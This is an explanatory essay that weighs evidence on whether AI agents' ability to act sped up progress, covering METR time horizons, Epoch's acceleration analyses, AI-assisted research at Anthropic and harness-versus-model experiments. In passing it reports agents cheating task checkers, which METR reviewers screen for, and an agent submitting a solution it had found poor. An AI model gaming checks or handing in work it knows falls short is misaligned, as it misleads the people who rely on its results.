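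This seems to be true of Claude. Guo and colleagues also scored how well each model carried out the steps of its work. On a 100-point scale, all three Claude models scored 5 to 8 points higher than predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost 14 points lower. Epoch had found its Claude pattern about a year earlier, in older models and with different tests, so the pattern is probably not just an accident of how Epoch filled in the missing scores.

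The written tests best predicted how well models planned and chose actions. They were least able to predict how well models recovered from errors and knew when to stop, which a model rarely has to do when it gives a single answer. This is the best statistical evidence that acting in a loop requires some additional ability, but it is only suggestive, because the study covers one kind of work and recovery can only be scored in runs where something has gone wrong.

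### Why the scores alone cannot decide

Models released years apart score differently on almost every test, which raises all the correlations between tests. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Any sensible test would rank those two models in the same order. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for half the variation in the general factor. Removing the effect of date cut the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%, so time explains only part of the factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which used a much smaller set of models, also found a general factor after removing the time trend.

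Controlling for release date does not account for how companies spend. A company that doubles its spending on mathematics, coding and agents in the same year will produce a model that is better at all three, even if no skill helps any other. Burnham suggests checking whether scores on an unusual test that no developer has trained for follow the general factor, but outsiders do not know what the models were trained on.

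Agent tests also require much reading and reasoning. An agent that misunderstands an error message will fail to repair a web server however well it handles the loop of acting and checking the result, so its score partly measures comprehension. Scores on agent tests will therefore correlate with scores on written tests even if acting is a separate skill.

Other problems make the correlation look too low. Many of the outside results in Epoch's collection come from different harnesses, and a poor harness can lower a good model's scores on agent tests. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models and found only weak correlations between tests of long documents and agent performance. With so few models, a couple of unusual results can change a correlation considerably.

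### Training matched models

An experiment could avoid most of these problems. Researchers would take one partly trained model, make four copies, and give each the same amount of further training on different material:

- The control copy reads more ordinary text.
- The reasoning copy works on written problems in mathematics and science.
- The transcript copy reads records of other agents' work.
- The acting copy tries tasks in a loop and learns from the results.

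All four would then get the same short lesson in writing tool calls, so that none would fail only because it did not know the format. The researchers would test them on written questions and on agent tasks in software that none had seen.

If acting is a separate ability, the copy trained to act should improve only on agent tasks, and the copy trained to reason should improve only on written ones. If both depend on one ability, each copy should improve on both kinds of task. The copy trained on transcripts would test Silver and Sutton's claim that models can learn things from experience that they cannot learn from human examples. If it did as well as the copy trained to act, a model could learn to act by reading transcripts.

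Experiments by the Russian technology company Yandex come close to testing part of this. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that had trained on difficult reasoning problems but had seen no tool use at that stage. After both received the same introductory agent training, it did substantially worse than a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on most agent tests. Adding records of tool use to the earlier training closed much of the gap. The version of Yandex's model trained on these records also learned more steadily in later reinforcement learning, and reached a higher level, than the version without them.

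Reasoning practice was therefore not enough to make a good agent. But the added material was also text, and some of it was ordinary multi-step documents that the company had rewritten as tool use. Mathematics needed special material too. The model solved 33% of the problems in a 2026 mathematics competition at least once in 32 attempts before the final training stage, which concentrated on reasoning, and 97% afterwards. Agent scores also rose during this stage, from 31% to 54% on SWE-bench Verified, but the stage included both tool use and reasoning, so the rise could have come from either or both.

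Some evidence suggests that practice with actions can help a model reason. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, trained a small model on a simulation of household tasks. At each step, the model saw an expert's action and a plausible alternative, reasoned about them and earned a reward for picking the expert's. Of the models they compared, it then had the highest average scores on a mathematics test and on the science test GPQA Diamond, although this training included no mathematics or science. However, the model wrote out its reasoning before each choice, so the benefit may have come from practice in reasoning rather than in acting.

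*Klear-AgentForge* (2025) reports a less encouraging result. After agent training, a model that had already specialised in reasoning did worse on every test than one that had not, mainly because it thought for so long before each tool call that it ran out of space before finishing the task. Its habit of thinking at length conflicted with the habit of calling tools, so the result is weak evidence on whether the underlying abilities are separate.

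None of these studies trained all four copies, and only Yandex's comes close to isolating the effect of practice with tools. So far, acting looks much like advanced mathematics. A model needs specific training to do it well, and companies differ in how much they provide, but generally stronger models tend to be better at it. Acting overlaps too much with general ability to be a different kind of ability, though a company could still build an agent that is much better than its exam results would suggest.

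## Whether progress sped up when models began to act

The move to acting could mark a turning point if models began to improve faster around the time they began to act, even if acting draws on the same general ability as writing and reasoning. The best-known evidence on this is METR's chart of time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the New York Times has compared the chart to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

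### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, because the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2.

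The 228 tasks that METR used in early 2026 cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the result of each. An agent attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the checker. METR then fits a curve for each agent:

p(t) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, σ is again the S-shaped curve, and β sets how quickly success falls each time t doubles. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, h was 59 minutes and β was about 0.7. With those values, the curve predicts an 80% chance of success on 15-minute tasks and a 20% chance on four-hour tasks.

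A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. The people METR times are new to the code they work on, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. In the web-server example, the administrator who set up the shop might find the missing semicolon in five minutes, but METR would record the half hour that a stranger needs. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

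### From one hour to 27

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Some people expected much faster progress that year because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought this might bring an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and saw no very large jumps.

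In January 2026 METR replaced some tasks, enlarged the set from 170 to 228 and retested 14 models. The doubling time depended on the tasks and on the year in which the trend line starts.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. With either set of tasks, the trend is faster when measured from a later date, as one would expect if progress sped up. But changing the tasks also cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although many of the models and tasks were the same. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of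 difficulty. The top row hardly reflects the change because METR had to keep the old estimates for models from before 2023.

By the spring, the new set of tasks was also nearly too easy to measure the models. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose distance from the trend is disputed. It warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks, so Kinniment and colleagues used longer and harder tasks for the November 2026 update. They found a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models.

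The new doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than the 131 days METR had found since 2023 but longer than the 89 days since 2024, so it does not show a further acceleration during 2026. Joining the old estimates to the new ones is also risky. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on the old tasks in February. At the new doubling time, the best model nine months later should have had a horizon of about 68 hours, but it had one of 27. Either the new tasks are harder than old tasks of the same length, or the February estimate was too high, which its wide confidence interval allows.

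METR's November tests of judgement, in which models designed evaluations and scored philosophical arguments, show a large gap between kinds of work. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, says the central question is how far progress on tasks that a program can check carries over to work where success is harder to define. For example, reinforcement learning has no quick score to use when training a model to choose a research direction. Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

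These results measure how good the models are, but a model can be well below human standard and still be improving quickly. METR found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the tests are too new to show whether it sped up in 2024.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested for a change of pace more directly. Its researchers took four measures of progress:

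- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into the single capability number described earlier
- METR's 50% time horizons, on a logarithmic scale
- an index built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools

They fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, meaning constant progress. Another was two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and one for all other models. A third was a line that could bend once. The other five steepened over time, and the most extreme reached infinity on a particular date.

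A flexible curve can fit almost any set of points, so the researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. They fitted the curve to the earlier models' results, measured its error over the following six months, then added the next result to the fitted data and repeated the test.

On three of the four measures, a single straight line since 2023 predicted worse than curves that allowed for acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across the three. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The conclusion held whether the researchers counted only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But on any one measure, several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so the study can't establish a precise rate of growth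 or whether progress is still accelerating.

The test also has a weakness, because the researchers already knew that reasoning models had arrived in 2024 when they chose to draw separate lines for them. Holding back data protects against overfitting, but not against using hindsight to choose the curve.

WeirdML V2 was the only measure that showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted its results best. It was also the only one without outside tools, which is possible evidence that acting changed the pace, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a bend would be hard to detect. Epoch also suggests that developers' recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such a restricted setting.

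### Changes that arrived together

Progress on the mathematics index sped up too, although most of its questions ask only for an answer and don't require a model to act. This is evidence against the view that acting caused the acceleration, and so are METR's horizons. GPT-4 already ran in a loop with tools when METR tested it, so the trend since 2023 compares agents with other agents. If horizons began to grow faster in 2024, the reason can't be that the earlier models only wrote text.

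Better training is a more natural explanation, since programs can check both code and mathematical answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check. This partly supports Silver and Sutton, who expected training on measured results to remove a limit on progress, but it does not support the stronger claim that models have to act on live systems to benefit.

The dates do not show what caused any speedup, because several changes happened at once. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and Anthropic released its first screen agent in October. Over the same few months, developers were relying more on reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power on each answer. Later models, such as o3, combined these changes. Separating their effects would require running older and newer models on the same tasks, with tools and long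 reasoning switched off in turn, to see which change removed the speedup. Epoch's study supports a change of pace in programming and mathematics around 2024, but it compares models as they were released, so it cannot isolate the cause.

### Agents that help build the next model

Models that act could also speed up progress indirectly. An agent that writes code and runs experiments can help a company develop its next model, and the resulting gains would show up in every kind of test, including written ones.

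METR looked for this effect in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR interviewed staff and studied internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times and the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. If these figures are right, this is a second acceleration, because the comparison period already includes the first reasoning models.

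The published measure is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR also concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, but readers cannot check its reasons. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about how to combine it.

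METR does not accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to models. Its independence is a reason to take the conclusion seriously, but outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement far more here than with the time horizons, for which METR has published its data and code.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to estimate how much AI would have to be helping for growth in capability to double. She did not take part in her METR colleagues' assessment or see the hidden evidence. She treats capability as the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the methods. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, the growth from better methods has to triple for the total to double, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. She allows for a factor of between two and three.

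Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling that rate without extra computing power takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She then makes an allowance for the easiest discoveries being made first, and arrives at roughly a tenfold increase. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

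The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of their own speed-up and Cotra's answer depends heavily on her assumptions. But if METR is right about the cause, this is the best evidence that models' ability to act has changed the pace of progress. The change would have come from agents doing research inside an AI company, which is a narrower claim than that models improved faster as soon as they could run commands.

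### Tidy tasks

Many critics of METR's chart object that the tasks are unlike real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people reposting the chart with the message that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. In METR's research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged their work as a whole.

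Other evidence supports this. One of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, reports that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

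This is a strong objection to reading the chart as a forecast of automation, but a weaker one to the claim that progress sped up. If horizons in real work were always one thirty-third of those on METR's tasks, they would lag by about five doublings, or 18 months at the November pace, but grow just as fast. The objection weakens the claim about pace only if that ratio changes over time.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with figures that OpenAI and Google reported from work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, and part of the difference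 could come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure those horizons directly. Still, anyone who infers a change of pace in ordinary work from METR's chart needs to explain data like these.

### Few tasks and a flat stretch

Measurements are weakest for the longest tasks. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of all 228 tasks lack valid human times. The uncertainty for a single model can also be large. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729.

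The trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but a change that affects old and new models by similar factors barely changes the slope of the trend. METR may also have used better professionals for harder tasks, though this has not been tested. If it did, it would have recorded those tasks as too short, which would make newer models' horizons look too short and the trend look slower than it is.

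METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 26 AI models. For most task lengths, each doubling did add about the same difficulty, but from about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

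Models crossed this flat stretch at about the time of the apparent acceleration. On the January tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes, GPT-4o had about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, had about an hour. Some of the rapid growth in 2024 may therefore reflect the tasks METR happened to have. The tasks can't explain all of it, because growth stayed fast afterwards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, nine months later, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling every 3.7 months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

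### No scale with equal steps

Any claim that AI progress sped up compares an earlier gain with a later one. Lewis points out that no measure of capability has equal steps, so even with better tasks and more data, a bend in a chart may come from the scale rather than from faster progress.

Suppose three successive models, released a year apart, score 10, 20 and 40. The gains are 10 and then 20, so progress has sped up. On a logarithmic scale the two gains are equal, so progress is steady. Taking the logarithm again makes the second gain smaller than the first, so progress has slowed. All three scales rank the models in the same order, and the scores don't show which scale measures capability.

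Epoch's index has units, but they come from the S-shaped curve its designers assumed. On a benchmark with a standard slope, moving from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and moving from 50% to 88% as two. The second improvement is twice as large only under that assumption. Using another curve of roughly the same shape would usually change the overall results very little. Lewis is more worried about the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, because people keep designing new benchmarks to distinguish the latest models.

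That could produce a false bend in the trend. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared from 2024, and Lewis calculates that they separate models about one and a half times as sharply as earlier benchmarks. Such tests suit reasoning models, so adding them might make steady improvement look like acceleration. METR's task set similarly combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and models were moving from the first group to the second in the same period. WeirdML V2, which is a single test, showed no acceleration. If Lewis is right, Epoch's three measures may agree because they share a distortion, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it seems. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, and WeirdML's straight line could also have the other explanations given above.

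Because a time horizon is in minutes and hours, it looks like a safer measure of progress than it is. The time people need for a task tends to rise exponentially with its difficulty, and on METR's tasks each extra 6 percentage points of success correspond to about one doubling of the horizon. The same results can therefore appear as steady gains in score or as explosive gains in hours. Taking the hours literally as amounts of capability leads to the strange conclusion that the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, because it raised the horizon from about 5 hours to about 12.

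One reply is that hours are the right unit for work because employers pay by the hour. Lewis accepts that an agent that can complete tasks that are twice as long might be about twice as productive, but finds the observed link between time horizons and economic value too loose to rely on.

### Which leaps survive

Some claims of a leap remain meaningful under Lewis's argument. Changing a measure's scale does not change the order of the models, so a reasoning model that scores higher than an ordinary model released at the same time is still the better of the two on that measure. This supports a weak form of Epoch's one-off jump. The claim that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast holds only in the units of each measure.

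METR's main result also holds when stated exactly: on a particular set of software tasks, with particular people as the standard, the length of tasks that agents complete half the time doubled about every 3.6 months. This result is about hours, so it remains true however capability is understood. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical puzzles and likewise treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark. METR also found that Anthropic's index rose about twice as fast. This does not establish that the company's models gained ability twice as fast, though the redacted evidence may include measures in other units.

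Two rates of progress on a test can be compared without assuming that each point represents the same amount of progress, as long as both cover the same range of scores. If one developer takes a year to raise its score from 20% to 40% and another takes six months to do the same, the second was faster. Most claims of acceleration compare different ranges, because the later models started where the earlier ones had stopped.

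Claims about very large differences can also be sound. Lewis grants that people can roughly rank gaps between things they cannot measure exactly. Most would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Likewise, one can reasonably say that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was larger than a routine update. The claim that one strong model improved on its predecessor by twice the usual amount is much harder to defend.

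Lewis prefers to ask about effects that can be measured in their own units, such as money spent, security incidents or jobs lost. Several programmers have told Lewis that they no longer write code by hand, yet the time-horizon trend shows nothing unusual when coding agents took over that work. This is better explained by a threshold in how people use models than by a change in the pace of progress. Lewis also suggests that earlier models, perhaps o3, might already have been good enough, and that the products built around them and users' habits took longer to catch up.

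## Whether the gain lies in the model or in the access it is given

Lewis suggests that products took longer to catch up than models did, which raises the question of how much of what agents can now do comes from the software around them, called the harness. If an older model could do most of the same work with better tools and permissions, the change is mainly one of engineering and access. The change is in the model if a new one does well in a simple harness and an old one does poorly in any harness.

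A harness gives a model access, meaning what it can see and change, and help, such as saved notes or a second model that rates proposed actions. Most experiments vary the help, but the argument about a turning point is largely about access.

### Crossing models with harnesses

Running several models in several harnesses on the same tasks separates the two causes. In this invented example, the numbers are percentages of server repairs completed.

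| | Plain harness | Elaborate harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| New model | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Average | 50 | 70 | 60 |

*MedicalHarness* (2026), which applies this design to medical tasks, defines a model's effect as its average score minus the overall average. Here that is −20 for the old model and +20 for the new one. The harness effects, calculated the same way, are −10 and +10. If the effects only added up, the old model would score 60 − 20 − 10 = 30 in the plain harness. It scores 20, and the 10-point difference is the interaction, which measures how well a particular model and harness suit each other. Squaring each effect and adding over the four combinations of model and harness gives 1,600 for the model, 400 for the harness and 400 for the interaction, so the model accounts for two thirds of the variation.

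If the model and the harness interact, there is also no single correct way to divide the credit for an improvement between them. Suppose a company moves from the old model in the plain harness to the new model in the elaborate one and gains 60 points. If it changes the model first, the new model adds all 60 points. If it changes the harness first, the harness adds 40 and the model adds 20.

### From special commands to a bare shell

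In 2024 the harness seemed to matter a lot. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues argued in *SWE-agent* (2024) that language models are a new kind of software user and, like human programmers, need interfaces built for them. On SWE-bench, their commands for searching, viewing and editing code put SWE-agent far ahead of earlier systems in which the model could not interact with the code.

A later harness from the same project, mini-SWE-agent, drops the special commands. It gives the model only Bash, a standard command shell, and the model has to compose its own commands (*SWE-MILE*, 2026). *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) cites reported scores in this harness of 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 69.6% for Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the original test. The best run in any harness reached 79.2%. These scores aren't directly comparable with SWE-agent's 12.5%, which came from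 the full test, but strong models evidently no longer need the special commands to do well.

Bulut then tried to separate the model's effect from the harness's statistically, using 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the data didn't help with this, because 93 of the 111 models had run in only one harness. In a subset of 35 runs, where ten models and ten harnesses overlapped, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. The model's share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 93%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

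Knowing the harness also did little to help predict a score. For 36 runs that paired a model and a harness that had each appeared before, but never together, Bulut's method was off by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The average of the same model's other runs was off by 7.2 points.

These shares depend on which models and harnesses people happened to submit. The leaderboard covers almost three years of models, which increases the model's share, and nearly every harness on it gives the model roughly the same access to a copy of the code. The results are therefore good evidence that clever prompts and retries matter less than the model, but little evidence of what would happen if the model could see or change more.

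The pairing of model and harness can still matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best score in the smaller group, 53%, with an agent from the software company EPAM, but GPT-4o solved only 26% of the tasks with the same agent. GPT-4o, the older model, did better in two other harnesses, at 38% to 39%. One of these, Agentless, gave it less freedom to act by taking it through a fixed sequence of finding, repairing and checking.

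*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested whether weak models gain the most from a good harness, as they do in the invented table, and found no such pattern on general-assistant tasks. The largest gap between harnesses, 28 percentage points, was for Opus, the most capable Anthropic model in the experiment. Perhaps a model needs a certain amount of skill before it can use the extra help.

### METR's check on its own harnesses

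METR compared harnesses because critics suspected that its choice of harness made its time horizons too short. It had used general-purpose harnesses instead of Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had refined for their own models. If the critics were right, some of the apparent progress in models could come from better ways of using them.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the time horizons of two models, each run in two harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in a plain ReAct loop. GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe, a METR harness in which the model considers strategy, proposes several actions, rates them and takes the highest-rated one. To judge whether the differences could be due to chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples,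 and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second leaned towards Triframe.

METR raised Opus's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens in case the company harnesses needed more, but the time horizon barely changed. Some failures seemed to come from habits suited to working with a person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run in Claude Code, Opus made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

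This comparison makes it unlikely that weak harnesses badly distort the time-horizon trend. It does not complete the two-way table, because each model was tested with a different pair of harnesses and no old model was tested. In preliminary results, Opus did better in ReAct than in Triframe while GPT-5 did the opposite, which would mean that a harness's effect depends on the model. All four harnesses let the model run commands, so the comparison tested the help a harness gives the model more than the access it gives.

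### The same games with a better memory

The harness mattered much more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long conversations.

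In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). There were similar gaps for two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*) and GPT-5.6 Sol (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

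| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between turns | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% | 30.5 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |

OpenAI obtained the 38.3% in its own set-up, which also kept reasoning and condensed old text, so the result is closely but not exactly comparable with the other two rows. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the maximum score, so it could not have gained more than 29.7 points.

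ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column without naming the harness. The two scores come from different harnesses, so the 92-point gap does not measure the model's improvement alone. The model accounts for 55 of those points if one changes the model first and 62 if one changes the harness first. The harness accounts for the other 37 or 30. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overcorrects, since GPT-6 Astra also scored eight times as much as its predecessor in the Standard harness.

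With the better memory, extra reasoning made little difference to the score. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at its low reasoning setting and 62.7% at its highest. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 98.0% and 98.6% at the same settings. The adapter also cut the cost of the run at the highest setting from about $26,000 to about $17,000, because the model could reuse earlier work.

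Weaker models also performed well with other harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. In June 2026 the team Tufa Labs won a milestone prize from ARC Prize (2026) with a small open model that wrote Python programs to solve each game. The team later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same in the Standard harness, though under different conditions.

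François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses that were built for the test or contain knowledge of its format. The distinction matters because a harness built for one kind of puzzle can contain much of the solution. The games are also unusually well suited to such help because their rules are fixed, so a player who remembers the rules or writes a program that imitates them has done most of what the game requires. The model did not gain more authority over anything outside the game in any of these cases.

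### One network, four ways to act on it

For an experiment on access itself, researchers have to change what the agent can do to the same system. Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026), in *ANI-Gamut*, did this with an emulated computer network of the kind an internet provider runs. They kept the task, network, model and means of observation the same, and changed only the interface through which the agent acted:

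- With a raw shell, the agent could type any command on a network device.
- A bounded command line allowed only configuration commands, protected the connection used for management, and saved a snapshot that the agent could restore.
- A stricter version of the bounded command line also banned particular destructive commands.
- With a typed service request, the agent filled in which customer and sites to connect. Ordinary software then made the changes on every device, checked them and reversed them if the check failed.

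The full scheme also includes a level at which the agent would edit a "source of truth", a master description of the network, and other software would change the devices to match it. Bracciale and colleagues describe this level but did not test it.

They tried two tasks, setting up a new service and rearranging the network of an existing customer with 25 sites. In some runs, they also introduced faults, such as lost data and unreachable devices.

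| Interface | New service | New service with faults | Rearranging 25 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shell | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Bounded command line | 7 of 20 | 2 of 4 | Not reported |
| With banned commands | 11 of 20 | 1 of 4 | Not reported |
| Typed service request | Not reported | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

The differences in the first column could be chance, and a list of banned commands can hardly help an agent solve anything. The last column is more convincing, even with only six runs per interface. If the two interfaces were equally good and exactly one succeeded in each of six pairs of runs, the same interface would succeed in all six about 3% of the time.

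The raw-shell agent established about 85% of the required connections each time, but never all of them. It used all 40 permitted steps and about 375,000 tokens, whereas the typed request took 3 steps and about 42,000 tokens. The true difference in steps and tokens is uncertain, because it is unknown how many steps the raw-shell agent would have needed to finish.

No agent damaged another customer's service through any interface, with or without faults. Bracciale and colleagues attribute this to the agents' tendency to give up instead of making things worse, and to the network's strict separation of customers. The bans on destructive commands therefore had no such damage to prevent. The result might differ on a network whose customers share firewall rules. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), an analysis of 60,112 safety test results, the harness likewise explained only 0.5% of the variation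 by itself, though its effect differed between benchmarks.

The study counts a run as a recovery if it encounters a fault and still ends with the right configuration and no damage. By that measure, the agent using typed requests recovered four times out of four, and the agent using the raw shell never did. But the typed requests sent changes over a channel that the faults did not affect, while the other agents had to read a disrupted network to choose each command. The experiment cannot separate the effect of that advantage from the effect of automatic checking and reversal.

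Access to information can matter as much as the tools to act. Bracciale and colleagues cite OperAID, a test in which an agent repairs the core software of a 5G phone network. Giving the agent tools that only read the system's state raised its success rate from 11% to 61%.

Better access can therefore turn failure into success without any change in the model. However, the typed request worked partly because engineers had already written the procedure for carrying it out. The softbot of 1994 was similarly limited to services its designers had described by hand. With typed requests, the agent has less to decide and can make only the changes the request form allows. A raw shell leaves more to the model but lets it reach almost anything. Bracciale and colleagues tested only one model, so their experiment fills a single row of the two-way table. A stronger model might have finished the last 15%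 of the connections through the shell.

### Models trained inside harnesses

Developers increasingly build models and harnesses together, whereas the two-way experiment treats them as parts that can be exchanged freely. Anthropic trains Claude on its standard tools, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced an update to the Codex harness along with the new model. The new pair completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous pair, but this gain cannot be divided between the model and the harness. Some models learn from the start to act through one kind of interface. *CUA-SWE* (2026) gives the example of UI-TARS, which learned to operate computers from screenshots.

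A model may then score badly in an unfamiliar harness because it lacks practice there. The poor score would look like an effect of the harness, although it came from the model's training. The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 could be unfair to OpenAI's models in this way if they have learned to rely on reasoning that the harness discards.

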